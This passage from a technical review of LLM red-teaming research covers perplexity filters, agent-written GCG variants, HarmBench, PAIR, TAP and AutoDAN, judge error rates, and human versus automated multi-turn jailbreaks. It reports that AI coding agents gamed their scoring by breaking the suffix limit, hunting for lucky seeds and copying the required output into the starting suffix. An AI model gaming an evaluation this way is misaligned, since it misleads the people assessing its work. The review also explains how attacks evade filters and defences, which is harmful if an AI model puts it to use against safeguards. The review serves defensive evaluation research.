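A perplexity of 100 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter blocks prompts that score above a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any plain AdvBench request, and the filter blocked essentially every GCG prompt. They also tried scoring prompts ten tokens at a time, so that a long, ordinary request can't hide a short, strange suffix.

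The filter also blocked ordinary instructions, about 6% of them when it scored whole prompts and 9% when it scored ten tokens at a time. That is too many for a product that rejects every prompt the filter flags. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of the same problem with code, links and mathematics, which are naturally hard to predict. A developer could still use the filter to choose which prompts to examine further.

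An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss. When Jain and colleagues gave it a weight of 10%, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the version that checks ten tokens at a time, and the attack was about as weak as using no suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten gave a better compromise between passing the filter and breaking the model. Even so, GCG could not do both well, whereas attacks on image classifiers can usually evade a detector and fool the classifier together.

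Later methods build fluency into the search. The suffixes from *AutoDAN* (2023), a gradient method that produces readable text, had a perplexity of 12, while the median for normal user prompts was 126. A filter would have to block over 90% of normal prompts to bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that BEAST, a more fluent search that doesn't use gradients, raised the maximum perplexity of only 2 out of 21 prompts.

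Variants of GCG that produce fluent text can't make most of the token swaps available to GCG. They are also less likely to find failures that no person would stumble on, which is the reason for running a gradient search. An evaluation needs both fluent and raw GCG attacks, because a system with a perplexity filter can score very well against raw GCG and have no protection against readable prompts.

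### Search algorithms written by AI agents

After 2023, researchers published dozens of variations on GCG, and in 2026 AI agents began writing new ones. In *Claudini* (posted in March 2026, last revised in November), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave coding agents a library of more than 30 earlier attack methods, a scoring script and a fixed computing budget for each attack. In every round, an agent studied the existing methods and results, wrote a new search algorithm, tested it and saved it. The main agent was Claude Code running Opus 4.6, and the others used GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1.

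In one experiment, the agents directly attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies whether text breaks a safety policy. An attack succeeded if the model labeled a request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as harmless. The best new algorithm succeeded on up to 80% of these requests, while no earlier method reached 50%.

The other experiment tested whether the agents could improve the search in general. They developed algorithms on small models for the task of making a model output a random sequence of tokens. This task is unrelated to safety, so tricks specific to jailbreaking didn't help. Panfilov and colleagues then ran the finished algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Each injection was a plain written instruction plus 20 searched tokens. The best algorithms from Opus and Kimi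 succeeded on all 50 test cases, GPT-5.5's best on 92%, and the best earlier method on 82%. The algorithms carried over to this model, but they searched for new suffixes using its gradients, so the result doesn't show that suffixes transfer.

The random-token task also allows a direct comparison of algorithms. The table gives the average loss per token on sequences the agents had not seen, and lower is better. A loss of 0.27 corresponds to a typical probability of 76% for each required token, and a loss of 7.62 to about 0.05%. "Tuned" means a standard program had searched for better settings.

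| Algorithm | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Average over five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned (best earlier method) | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| One of Claude's two best | 0.27 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

Claude's algorithm was far ahead on Qwen, the model Claude had developed it on, and on Llama 3, which Claude had not used in development. On Llama 2 it did slightly worse than the original GCG. BEAST, whose search favours natural text, averaged 13.58 in the same comparison, which gives some idea of how much a preference for fluency weakens an attack. That figure overstates BEAST's weakness as a jailbreak, because the task was to force models to produce random tokens, and a search that favours natural text is poorly suited to it.

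Most of the agents' gains came from combining published ideas and adjusting settings. Most of the versions the agents wrote only changed the settings of an earlier version. Opus and Kimi, working separately, arrived at the same combination of two earlier methods. The agents' most original contributions were ways to help a search progress again after it had stopped improving. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm, but they regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, partly because their set-up made agents run a full attack to test each idea.

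Tuning accounts for much of the apparent progress. In the first version of the study, Panfilov and colleagues reported 56% for the best earlier method on Meta-SecAlign and at most 10% on the OpenAI model. In the November revision, those figures rose to 82% and just under 50%. The revised OpenAI figure is higher than the 40% first reported for the agents' own best algorithm. A defence that looks strong against GCG at default settings may therefore have faced a poorly tuned attack.

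The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude stopped improving its algorithm and began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, trying different random seeds to find a lucky one, and starting each search from the previous best answer. The training loss fell almost to zero, but the results on new cases didn't improve. GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that it could copy the required output into the starting suffix. An evaluator who gives this work to agents needs test cases that the agents can't see and someone to read the code.

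Each run used five A100 GPUs, a modest amount of computing for a large laboratory, and the agent required a subscription costing between $20 and $200. But the attacks need the target's weights, and the searches against Meta-SecAlign worked on token IDs rather than text. If someone typed one of those suffixes into a chat window, the software might split it into different tokens, and the attack could fail.

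Nasr and colleagues judged in October 2025 that gradient attacks on language models were "still unreliable" and recommended methods that work on text directly, although their own gradient attack had a 96% success rate against one defence. The agents' algorithms fix part of this problem, since much of the unreliability came from settings that nobody had tuned. Performance still varies between models, as the Llama 2 result shows, and the search still requires the model's weights. A developer has the weights of its own models and can run a tuned search before release. Outside testers of a closed model usually can't, so the recommendation to use text-based methods still applies to them.

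## HarmBench: automated methods and fixed human templates on one test

Testers who lack a model's weights can't run a gradient search on it, but they can have another language model write the attacks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, February 2024) tested 18 attack methods against 33 models under the same rules. The benchmark helped make PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, three methods from late 2023, standard baselines. It also included an entry for human-written jailbreaks, so its results can look like a contest between people and machines.

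### PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) automates the way a person revises a prompt after a refusal. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, give an attacker model the harmful request, a few examples and instructions to try role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. The attacker writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker gets back the prompt, the reply and the judge's score, notes what to improve and writes another version. The target doesn't see the earlier prompts. PAIR produces one readable prompt for each request and needs only black-box access to the target.

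Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations per request, each with up to three prompts, for a limit of 90 queries. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against the open model Vicuna 13B, 48% against GPT-4 and 4% against Llama 2 7B. Successes took an average of 10, 24 and 56 queries respectively, excluding failures, which used all 90. Most successes came on the first or second prompt of a conversation, so much of PAIR's strength seems to come from trying 30 different openings rather than from revising prompts after refusals.

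*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which adds branching and pruning to PAIR. The attacker writes four variations of each surviving prompt instead of one. An evaluator model discards variations that have drifted from the original request before the program sends the rest to the target. After the target replies, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round, for up to ten rounds. The inputs, output and access are the same as for PAIR. On 50 requests to GPT-4, TAP succeeded 90% of the time with an average of 29 queries, compared with 60% and 40 queries for PAIR. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded 60% of the time with an average of 116 queries.

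They also removed each addition in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests, using 23 queries on average. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times because each run used fewer queries. Without the check for off-topic prompts, success was 72% and the average number of queries more than doubled, probably because off-topic prompts sometimes displaced useful ones from the ten that were kept.

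HarmBench includes AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm by Liu, Xu and colleagues that shares its name with another 2023 method, the gradient method described earlier. It starts from a jailbreak that a person wrote and has GPT-4 reword it into a population of variants. It scores each variant by how likely the target is to begin its reply with an agreeable opening, which is also what GCG, the gradient search for suffixes, tries to maximise. It keeps the best variants, swaps sentences between others, substitutes words that appear in high-scoring prompts and occasionally has GPT-4 reword one. The search ends when the reply contains no refusal phrase, or after 100 rounds.

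AutoDAN produces a long, readable prompt. The attacker needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients, so in practice the method suits open models. Liu and colleagues measured running time rather than queries, and reported about 12 minutes per prompt on one A100. The method also depends on the human-written prompt it starts from. On Llama 2, a basic version of the search succeeded on 27% of requests when it started from a generic prompt and 42% when it started from the human-written one, which worked on only 2% by itself.

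### What HarmBench tested

Readers could not rank these methods from the papers that introduced them, because the evaluations differed too much. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. They also found that changing the number of tokens the target generated could change a success rate by up to 30% when the judge only checked for refusal phrases.

HarmBench has 510 "behaviours", which are harmful things to ask a model to do. Of these, 200 are short requests like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 come with an image. The contextual requests are the closest to serious misuse because they ask for something specific that the attacker couldn't look up. In a small check, a researcher using Google could answer half of a sample of AdvBench requests and none of the contextual ones.

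The judge was a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to classify responses. It counted an attack as successful if the model did what the request asked or clearly tried to, so code with errors still counted. They wanted to measure a model's willingness to help separately from its ability. Copyright requests had a stricter test, in which a program checked whether the protected text had appeared.

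The table gives success rates, in percent, on the 320 text requests in the test set. The first column averages results over the 19 open models that every text method attacked. R2D2 is a 7-billion-parameter model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to refuse GCG attacks, which they updated during training. Zephyr 7B is the closest comparison without that training.

| Attack | 19 open models | Llama 2 7B | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 1 |
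|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, run on the target | 54.2 | 31.9 | 69.4 | 6.3 | – | – |
| GCG, suffixes from Llama 2 and Vicuna | 45.4 | 19.3 | 60.9 | 0.0 | 22.3 | 12.5 |
| AutoDAN | 52.4 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 17.2 | – | – |
| PAIR | 45.9 | 9.4 | 59.1 | 47.8 | 33.8 | 10.9 |
| TAP | 51.5 | 9.1 | 67.8 | 61.9 | 37.6 | 7.8 |
| TAP, prompts found on GPT-4 | 54.1 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 54.9 | 57.7 | 1.6 |
| Human templates | 34.2 | 0.7 | 66.5 | 13.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
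| Plain request | 29.5 | 0.6 | 67.8 | 15.0 | 9.7 | 5.6 |

No method scored highest on every model. GCG was far ahead on Llama 2, AutoDAN on Zephyr and TAP on R2D2. AutoDAN had the highest score in the table on one model and failed completely on another. Liu and colleagues had reported 61% for AutoDAN on Llama 2, but they had removed the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and noted that AutoDAN did poorly against a strong system prompt. This may explain why their result differs from HarmBench's.

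GCG's success rate was 69% against Zephyr but only 6% against R2D2, while TAP's was 68% against Zephyr and 62% against R2D2. An evaluation that used only GCG would therefore have made R2D2 look robust.

Two features of the test lower the scores. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test and rarely succeed under the strict rule, so an overall score of 75% is close to the maximum. On Zephyr, AutoDAN succeeded on 97% of the non-copyright requests. Mazeika and colleagues also saved money by replacing the commercial models that some methods use with Mixtral, an open model. This substitution probably explains why prompts that TAP had found on GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, did much better on GPT-4 Turbo than a TAP search aimed directly at GPT-4 Turbo.

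In HarmBench, robustness didn't increase with size within any of the six model families compared, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Anthropic's 2022 study had found that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, at least by the company's automatic score. Robustness in HarmBench depended far more on a model's family than on its size, which suggests that training made most of the difference.

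### Why the human entry scored poorly

The human entry was a fixed set of jailbreak templates that people had shared online, with each request pasted into them. On the 19 open models, the templates ranked tenth of 16 text entries, including the plain request. They beat three gradient methods but scored less than five points above the plain request.

On the eight closed text models, the human templates succeeded 7% of the time on average, compared with 14% for plain requests. Results from two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest why. From the June 2023 version to the November one, the templates' success rate fell from 25% to 3%, while that of plain requests rose from 22% to 34%. OpenAI had probably trained the later version to recognise well-known templates, in which case using one made the model more likely to refuse.

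In HarmBench, PAIR could revise its prompt after each refusal, whereas the people who wrote the human templates never saw how these models replied. The scoring widened the gap, because HarmBench averages over all of a method's prompts. The human score therefore describes a typical template, while PAIR and TAP submit the prompt their search selected. A person would try several templates and keep the one that worked. Chao and colleagues, who used ten popular templates as a human reference, acknowledged that their comparison wasn't fair either, because choosing the most successful templates favoured the human side.

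AutoDAN starts from this kind of template and revises it for each target, so its results give a rough idea of how much adaptation helps. On Vicuna 7B, the fixed templates scored 39% and AutoDAN 66%. HarmBench also allowed only a single prompt and reply, and people who later attacked its requests over several turns did much better, as the next section describes. The low human score is good evidence that public jailbreaks become less effective over time, but it provides almost no information about what a skilled person could do.

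### How automated judges go wrong

Every number in the table also depends on the judge. HarmBench's judge matched human labels 93% of the time, compared with 88% for a GPT-4 judge from earlier work and 70% for a list of refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues also gave the judges random harmless paragraphs, which should all count as failed attacks. The refusal-phrase list classified only 28% of them correctly, because it counts any text without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

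A judge can also get the success rate right while counting the wrong replies as successes. Liu and colleagues had five people judge 50 replies that Llama 2 gave to GCG prompts, and by majority vote 14% were successes. Checking the replies against a list of refusal phrases also gave 14%. But the two methods differed on 12 of the 50 replies, so only one reply was a success by both. The rate was 24% with GPT-4 as the judge and 74% with GPT-3.5.

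The effect of these errors depends on how robust the target is. If *s* is the true success rate, the judge will report

*m* = *s*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *s*)FPR,

where FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes, and FNR (the false negative rate) is the share of real successes that it misses. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 had an FPR of 16% and an FNR of 7%. With those rates, a model that attacks really break 10% of the time would appear to break 24% of the time. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, had an FPR of 7% and an FNR of 47%, so a model with a true rate of 80% would appear to have one of 44%. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they thought false successes were the worse error. That is reasonable for someone presenting a new attack, but a developer deciding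 whether a model is safe has more reason to worry about the successes it misses.

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless reply. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) introduced a judge that scores how much useful information a reply gives to someone making such a request. Existing judges significantly overstated how effective jailbreaks were compared with human ratings, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make it less capable, so it agreed to help but did so poorly. HarmBench can't detect this because its rules deliberately count a model's failed attempt at a harmful task as a successful attack. Its scores measure how often a model's refusals give way, while StrongREJECT's come closer to measuring how much an attacker gains.

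The judge's mistakes matter more when an attack uses search. Nasr and colleagues, in their study of twelve defences, warn that an automated attack can exploit the judge instead of the target. PAIR stops at the first reply that passes, so one false positive in 90 tries is enough to record a success. If the judge had an independent 7% chance of wrongly passing each failed prompt, a false success would be almost certain (1 − 0.93^90 = 99.9%). In practice, judges rarely count a flat refusal as a success, and PAIR recorded no successes against Claude 2. The risk is greatest with replies that are long, on topic and evasive, which a search for high scores is likely to produce.

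One precaution is to use different judges for searching and scoring. HarmBench supplies a second judge, built on another model, for use during attacks. On the same hand-labelled replies, this search judge made 51 errors and the scoring judge 41, with 26 in common. Going by those counts, the scoring judge would also mislabel about half of the replies that the search judge mislabels, so the precaution helps but doesn't solve the problem.

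Human checking deals with the rest. Reading every claimed success removes the false positives, which is affordable when successes are few. To find the false negatives, someone also has to read a random sample of the claimed failures. With both error rates in hand, an evaluator can rearrange the formula above to estimate the true rate:

*s* = (*m* − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

The judge's error rates need measuring again for each attack and target, since a judge that handles short refusals well may do badly with elaborate role-play. The readers who label replies shouldn't know which attack produced them, a rule that Mehrotra and colleagues followed. People also make mistakes, but they are fairly consistent on clear-cut requests, and Chao and colleagues reported 95% agreement among their three experts.

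### HarmBench in 2026

The models in HarmBench's published table date from 2023 or earlier, so its scores aren't evidence about any current frontier model. A model in 2026 also has no single HarmBench score, because the result depends on which attacks the tester runs. Scores can be close to zero with old prompts and close to the maximum with new attacks. Claude 2, a model from 2023, already complied with only 0.2% of the template prompts and 1.9% of the plain requests, while Song and colleagues' trained attacker scored close to the maximum on a standard set of harmful requests. When scores bunch together at one end, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates one model from another. A very low score may also mean only that the developer trained on the requests, which have been public since 2024.

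The list of requests has stayed useful longer than the prompts, because researchers can still compare two new attacks by running both on the same requests, with the same judge and budget. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls HarmBench especially valuable for safety training in which developers repeatedly attack a model and train it on the failures.

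The old prompts work best as a regression test, which checks that a new version of a model hasn't lost protection that an earlier one had. They take little work to replay and are the same every time. Passing means little, for the reasons above, but if a template from 2023 still works on a model, its developer should fix that before paying anyone to look for new faults.

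## Two comparisons of people and automation that point in opposite directions

HarmBench included human-written jailbreaks only as fixed templates, so it did not test how well people do when they can respond to a model. Two later studies tested this and reached opposite conclusions. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that skilled people broke defences that automated attacks rarely got past. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found that users of a public hacking platform succeeded more often when they automated their attacks. In both studies, the more successful side had advantages unrelated to whether it was human or automated.

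### Expert red-teamers against four defences

Li and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for AI developers, used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. They tested four defences, all built on the open model Llama 3 8B:

- RR (representation rerouting), also known as circuit breakers, changes the model's internal representations of harmful text so that it produces gibberish instead.
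- LAT (latent adversarial training) trains the model to stay safe while the trainers disturb its internal activity.
- DERTA trains the model to break off and refuse partway through a harmful reply.
- CYGNET is a closed model from the security firm Gray Swan that also uses circuit breakers.

The attackers were professionals. The vast majority had tested at least three leading language models before release, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university. They worked through a chat window with no access to the model's internals. Each person had 30 minutes per request. If the first person got only part of a harmful answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. Attackers could therefore spend up to 90 minutes on one request, although successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

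A human attack counted as a success only if the attacker, a separate reviewer and GPT-4o all labeled the reply harmful and responsive to the request. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the successes that reviewers had approved. For automated attacks, GPT-4o checked the replies first and one person reviewed those it flagged, rejecting 166 of 630. The checks were slightly stricter for human attacks, so they can't explain why those attacks did better.

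The automated side consisted of six single-turn attacks run with HarmBench's default settings. They included GCG, which uses gradient search, and PAIR, which uses an attacker model. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each side succeeded.

| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4 | 5.8 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
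| Any of the automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 |

The study's main claim is that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. This describes LAT well, but people succeeded about half the time on RR, and automated attacks already had considerable success on DERTA. Li and colleagues didn't run automated attacks on CYGNET. They took the zeros for it from its developers' paper, and they warn against comparing those directly with the human results.

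Scale AI published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, or between five and six per conversation on average. The full study produced about 700 successes, but the company withheld sensitive and export-controlled material. Some of these successes came from a separate experiment on unlearning, a technique meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The red-teamers tried to recover answers to 43 questions about biology that could be misused. They had no training in biosecurity and found the 30-minute limit too short, so Li and colleagues removed it and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work in total. The red-teamers recovered 51% of the answers, compared with 26% for the six automated attacks combined.

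### How much of the gap comes from taking turns

People could hold a conversation with the model, while every algorithm had to succeed with a single prompt. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests used more than one turn. The gap therefore combines the effect of a human attacker with the effect of several turns. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results don't show human red-teaming to be superior. They had wanted to include Crescendo, an automated attack that gradually leads a conversation from harmless questions to a harmful answer, but its code wasn't yet public.

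People had other advantages too. They could change the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, and send as many messages as they liked within the time limit. They also attacked the same defence repeatedly and could apply what they learned to the next request, whereas PAIR starts afresh on every request. In a survey afterwards, several described a favourite tactic that worked on one defence but failed on another, so they had to find another.

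Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) made the most direct check in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They ran Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, against RR, one of the same defences, with up to ten turns and ten chances to back up and try another route. It succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, close to the 51.7% of requests on which people had succeeded. RR's developers had reported an average of 3.8% for a range of single-turn attacks. The comparison between Crescendo and people is rough, because Crescendo faced only ten requests, chosen by the researchers, and a language model judged the results. The researchers found that its verdicts didn't always match their own idea of a success. Even so, an automated attacker with several turns clearly did far better against RR than the single-turn attacks had.

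The same researchers offer a reason for the difference. They trained classifiers on single-turn examples to recognise harmful replies from the model's internal representations, and the classifiers were over 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then tested the classifiers on five successful Crescendo conversations, varying how much of the earlier conversation they included in the input. The more they included, the less of the final harmful reply the classifiers labelled as harmful. RR's training also relied on single-turn examples, so RR may fail to recognise the same harmful text at the end of a long conversation.

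*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five automated multi-turn attacks under common conditions and showed that their results depend heavily on the test rules. One attack, FITD, scored 86.8% against GPT-4o with its own judge but only 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Another, X-Teaming, fell from 87.9% to 71.7% when its limit dropped from 50 messages to ten and it could no longer restart. Crescendo's score fell by fewer points. Against Llama 3 8B with no added defence, it scored 61% with its own judge, 53% when three judges had to agree, and 46% when it was also limited to ten messages.

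Those last figures suggest that people had some advantage beyond the extra turns. People broke RR, a hardened version of the same model, on 52% of requests and LAT on 75%. The comparison is only suggestive because the requests and judges weren't identical. Stronger automated attackers have also appeared since.

### The same attacker with one turn and with five

The cleanest way to isolate turns is to give one attacker both conditions. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, came close to this in June 2026 with AdvGRPO, a method for training attacker models by reinforcement learning. The attacker makes several attempts at the same harmful objective, and a judge scores the target's replies. Leaving aside some further rewards, the score is

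*A* = *a*(*c* + *d*)/200,

where *a* measures how well the reply fits the objective, *c* how harmful it is and *d* how detailed, each from 0 to 10. A reply that ignores the objective earns nothing, however harmful it is. The training then rewards each attempt by how it compares with the others in its group, using (*A* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *μ* is the group's average score and *σ* its standard deviation. In the multi-turn version, the attacker reads each reply before writing its next message, and every turn receives its own score.

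The table gives success rates, in percent, on HarmBench's 200 short requests. All the attackers were Qwen2.5 models, and all the training was against GPT-4.1.

| Attacker | Target | One turn | Up to five turns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | GPT-4.1 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 8.0 |
| 14B, untrained | GPT-4.1 | 33.0 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
| 7B, trained | GPT-4.1 | 69.5 | 84.5 | 15.0 |
| 14B, trained | GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 11.5 |
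| 14B, trained | Phi-4-mini | 67.5 | 82.0 | 14.5 |
| 14B, trained | Gemma 2 9B | 68.5 | 86.0 | 17.5 |
| 14B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 | 88.5 | 27.5 |

Extra turns helped in every row, by 8 to 27.5 points. Training helped more, raising the 14B model's single-turn success rate against GPT-4.1 by 46.5 points, so part of the gap in the 2024 study may have come from weak automated attackers. Extra turns also help little when the attacker can't use them. A version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to remove its tendency to refuse succeeded on 14% of requests with one turn and 13.5% with several.

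The gains for the trained models probably overstate the effect of conversation. The multi-turn attacker started as a trained single-turn attacker and then received further training. It also had up to five chances to get a harmful reply. A single-turn attacker with a second try would match the 91% against GPT-4.1 if it succeeded on 56% of the requests it had failed the first time.

Many comparisons of multi-turn and single-turn attacks don't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of extra attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. But five independent prompts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5). Real prompts aren't fully independent and would do somewhat worse, but the two figures can't show how much the conversation itself contributed. *MultiBreak*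 (2026) also found that conversations worked better than single prompts for the same harmful goals, but it used single prompts written by a different method. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by letting PAIR send up to five separate prompts when the multi-turn methods get five turns.

Multiple turns may matter more for finding an attack than for delivering it. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewrote each of the 537 published human jailbreaks as a single prompt in three formats. Against GPT-4o, the original conversations succeeded 71.5% of the time and the single prompts 68% to 86%. Against Llama 3 70B, the conversations succeeded 67% of the time and the single prompts 59% to 63%. People needed the conversation to work out what to ask, but once they had done so, a single message kept most of the advantage. However, Ha and colleagues tested ordinary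 models, and a defence such as RR, which was trained specifically on single prompts, might stop more of the rewritten attacks.

None of this work tests one automated attacker on RR or LAT with equal numbers of single prompts and turns, so we can't tell exactly how much each factor contributed to the 2024 gap. The most likely explanation is that most of it came from the turns and the weakness of the automated attackers. The gains in the AdvGRPO table are much smaller than the 46 and 70 points that separated people from the best automated attack on RR and LAT, but its targets had no defence built around single-turn attacks. Extra turns should help attackers much more when a defence is built that way and is weaker against longer conversations, as RR's seems to be.

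### Scripts and hand-typed attacks on Crucible

The study by Mulla and colleagues used records from Crucible, a free platform where the security company Dreadnode hosts hacking challenges. In many of them, the player must extract a secret string that the model has been instructed to protect. In others, the player must make a model produce a particular phrase or get an agent to run forbidden commands. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges involving language models. The targets were mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and versions of Llama 3, all much less capable than the models of late 2026.

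Players could type into a chat window or send prompts from a program, and Dreadnode supplied sample code. Nobody recorded which they were doing, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They divided the records into 19,823 sessions, starting a new one whenever a player paused for more than five minutes, and classified them in three steps:

1. Simple rules settled the obvious cases. Sessions with more than 1,000 prompts, or more than 40 in a minute, counted as automated, and sessions with ten or fewer counted as manual. The researchers also labelled 159 sessions by hand.
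2. They trained a classifier on those labels. It relied most on the number of prompts, the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing.
3. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o read the sessions that the classifier thought might be automated. If either model saw signs of automation, the session counted as automated.

The result was 868 automated sessions, which doesn't quite fit the stated rule, since GPT-4o alone had flagged 881. The researchers think they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated, because they preferred that error to missing automated ones.

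The success rates of 69.5% and 47.6% are calculated over pairs of a user and a challenge, not over sessions or single attempts. A pair succeeds if that user ever solves that challenge. Only 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but 49% of pairs did. A pair counted as automated if any of its sessions was automated, so the 69.5% includes people who also worked by hand.

| Approach to a challenge | Pairs | Solved |
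|---|---|---|
| Automated sessions only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automated and manual sessions | 187 | 63.1% |
| Manual sessions only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |

The 347 pairs with any automation make up 5.2% of all pairs, though Mulla and colleagues sometimes describe this figure as a share of users.

In this study, automation means that a program sent the prompts. A person may still have written each prompt, or written a template that the program filled in with thousands of variations. The study therefore compares two ways of working and provides little evidence about whether algorithms or people write better attacks.

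Manual work was faster when it succeeded. The median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a ratio of nearly eight, although the paper reports 5.2. On one challenge in a series about extracting a secret, the medians were 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 with automation. On challenges that connected a model to a database or other tools, however, automation was faster by a median of 12 minutes.

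These times are hard to interpret. They run from a user's first submission to the successful one, including breaks. If someone tried by hand, gave up and returned the next day with a script, all of that time counted as automated. Time spent writing code before the first submission didn't count. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed. And people who can solve a challenge by hand in two minutes have no reason to write a program for it.

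### Who chose to automate

Players chose whether to automate, and those who did may have been better attackers to begin with. Writing a script takes some programming skill and suggests that a player intends to keep going. Many of the others were probably just curious, and the study counted a visitor who typed three prompts and left as a manual failure. Across all users, the median number of attempts was 18, and 41% never solved anything.

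This problem is worse because the researchers used the number of prompts to identify automated sessions. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions eight, so some of the difference in success must come from comparing people who kept trying with people who stopped. One automated session solved a challenge on its 614th attempt, long after a person typing by hand would almost certainly have given up. This persistence is a real benefit of automation, but it doesn't show how the two approaches compare for the same number of prompts.

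Players could also turn to a script after finding a promising approach by hand, and their discovery would then count towards automation's success rate. More than half of the automated pairs included manual sessions, and the paper doesn't report which kind of session came first or produced the solution. The opposite bias is also possible, because some players probably automated only after failing by hand. That would make automation look less effective than it is, and may be why the mixed pairs had a lower success rate than the purely automated ones.

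The choice of challenges doesn't seem to explain the gap. Mulla and colleagues suspected that players automated more on hard challenges, and they published success rates for each challenge. If the automated pairs had succeeded at the manual rate for each challenge, about 48% would have succeeded, almost the same as the overall manual rate. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often with fewer than ten automated pairs. It remains unclear how much of the 22-point gap comes from the scripts and how much from the people who wrote them.

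The Crucible records show that players who automated solved more challenges, and that many players eventually succeeded against models that resisted 98% of individual attempts. But the records aren't enough to establish that a script would raise the average player's success rate by 22 points. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning players to the chat window or a script, with the same time limit.

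The result from Li and colleagues is firmer because its main conclusion doesn't depend on comparing people with automation. A defence is weak if people with only a chat window can break it on half or more of the requests, usually in about a quarter of an hour, as they did in this study. A developer who had tested RR or LAT only with the six automated attacks would have missed this weakness. Automated multi-turn attacks could probably have revealed much of it, so the study is stronger evidence for testing with multi-turn conversations than for testing with people.

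## Twelve defences attacked by algorithms and by a public contest

The automated attacks that failed against RR and LAT ran at default settings, so it remained unclear how well automated attacks with more resources would work. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using extensive resources and methods adapted to each defence. They also ran a public contest against some of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

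### The defences

The twelve defences fall into four families:

- Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers (the defence called RR in the previous section), StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
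- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate programs that block text they classify as an attack.
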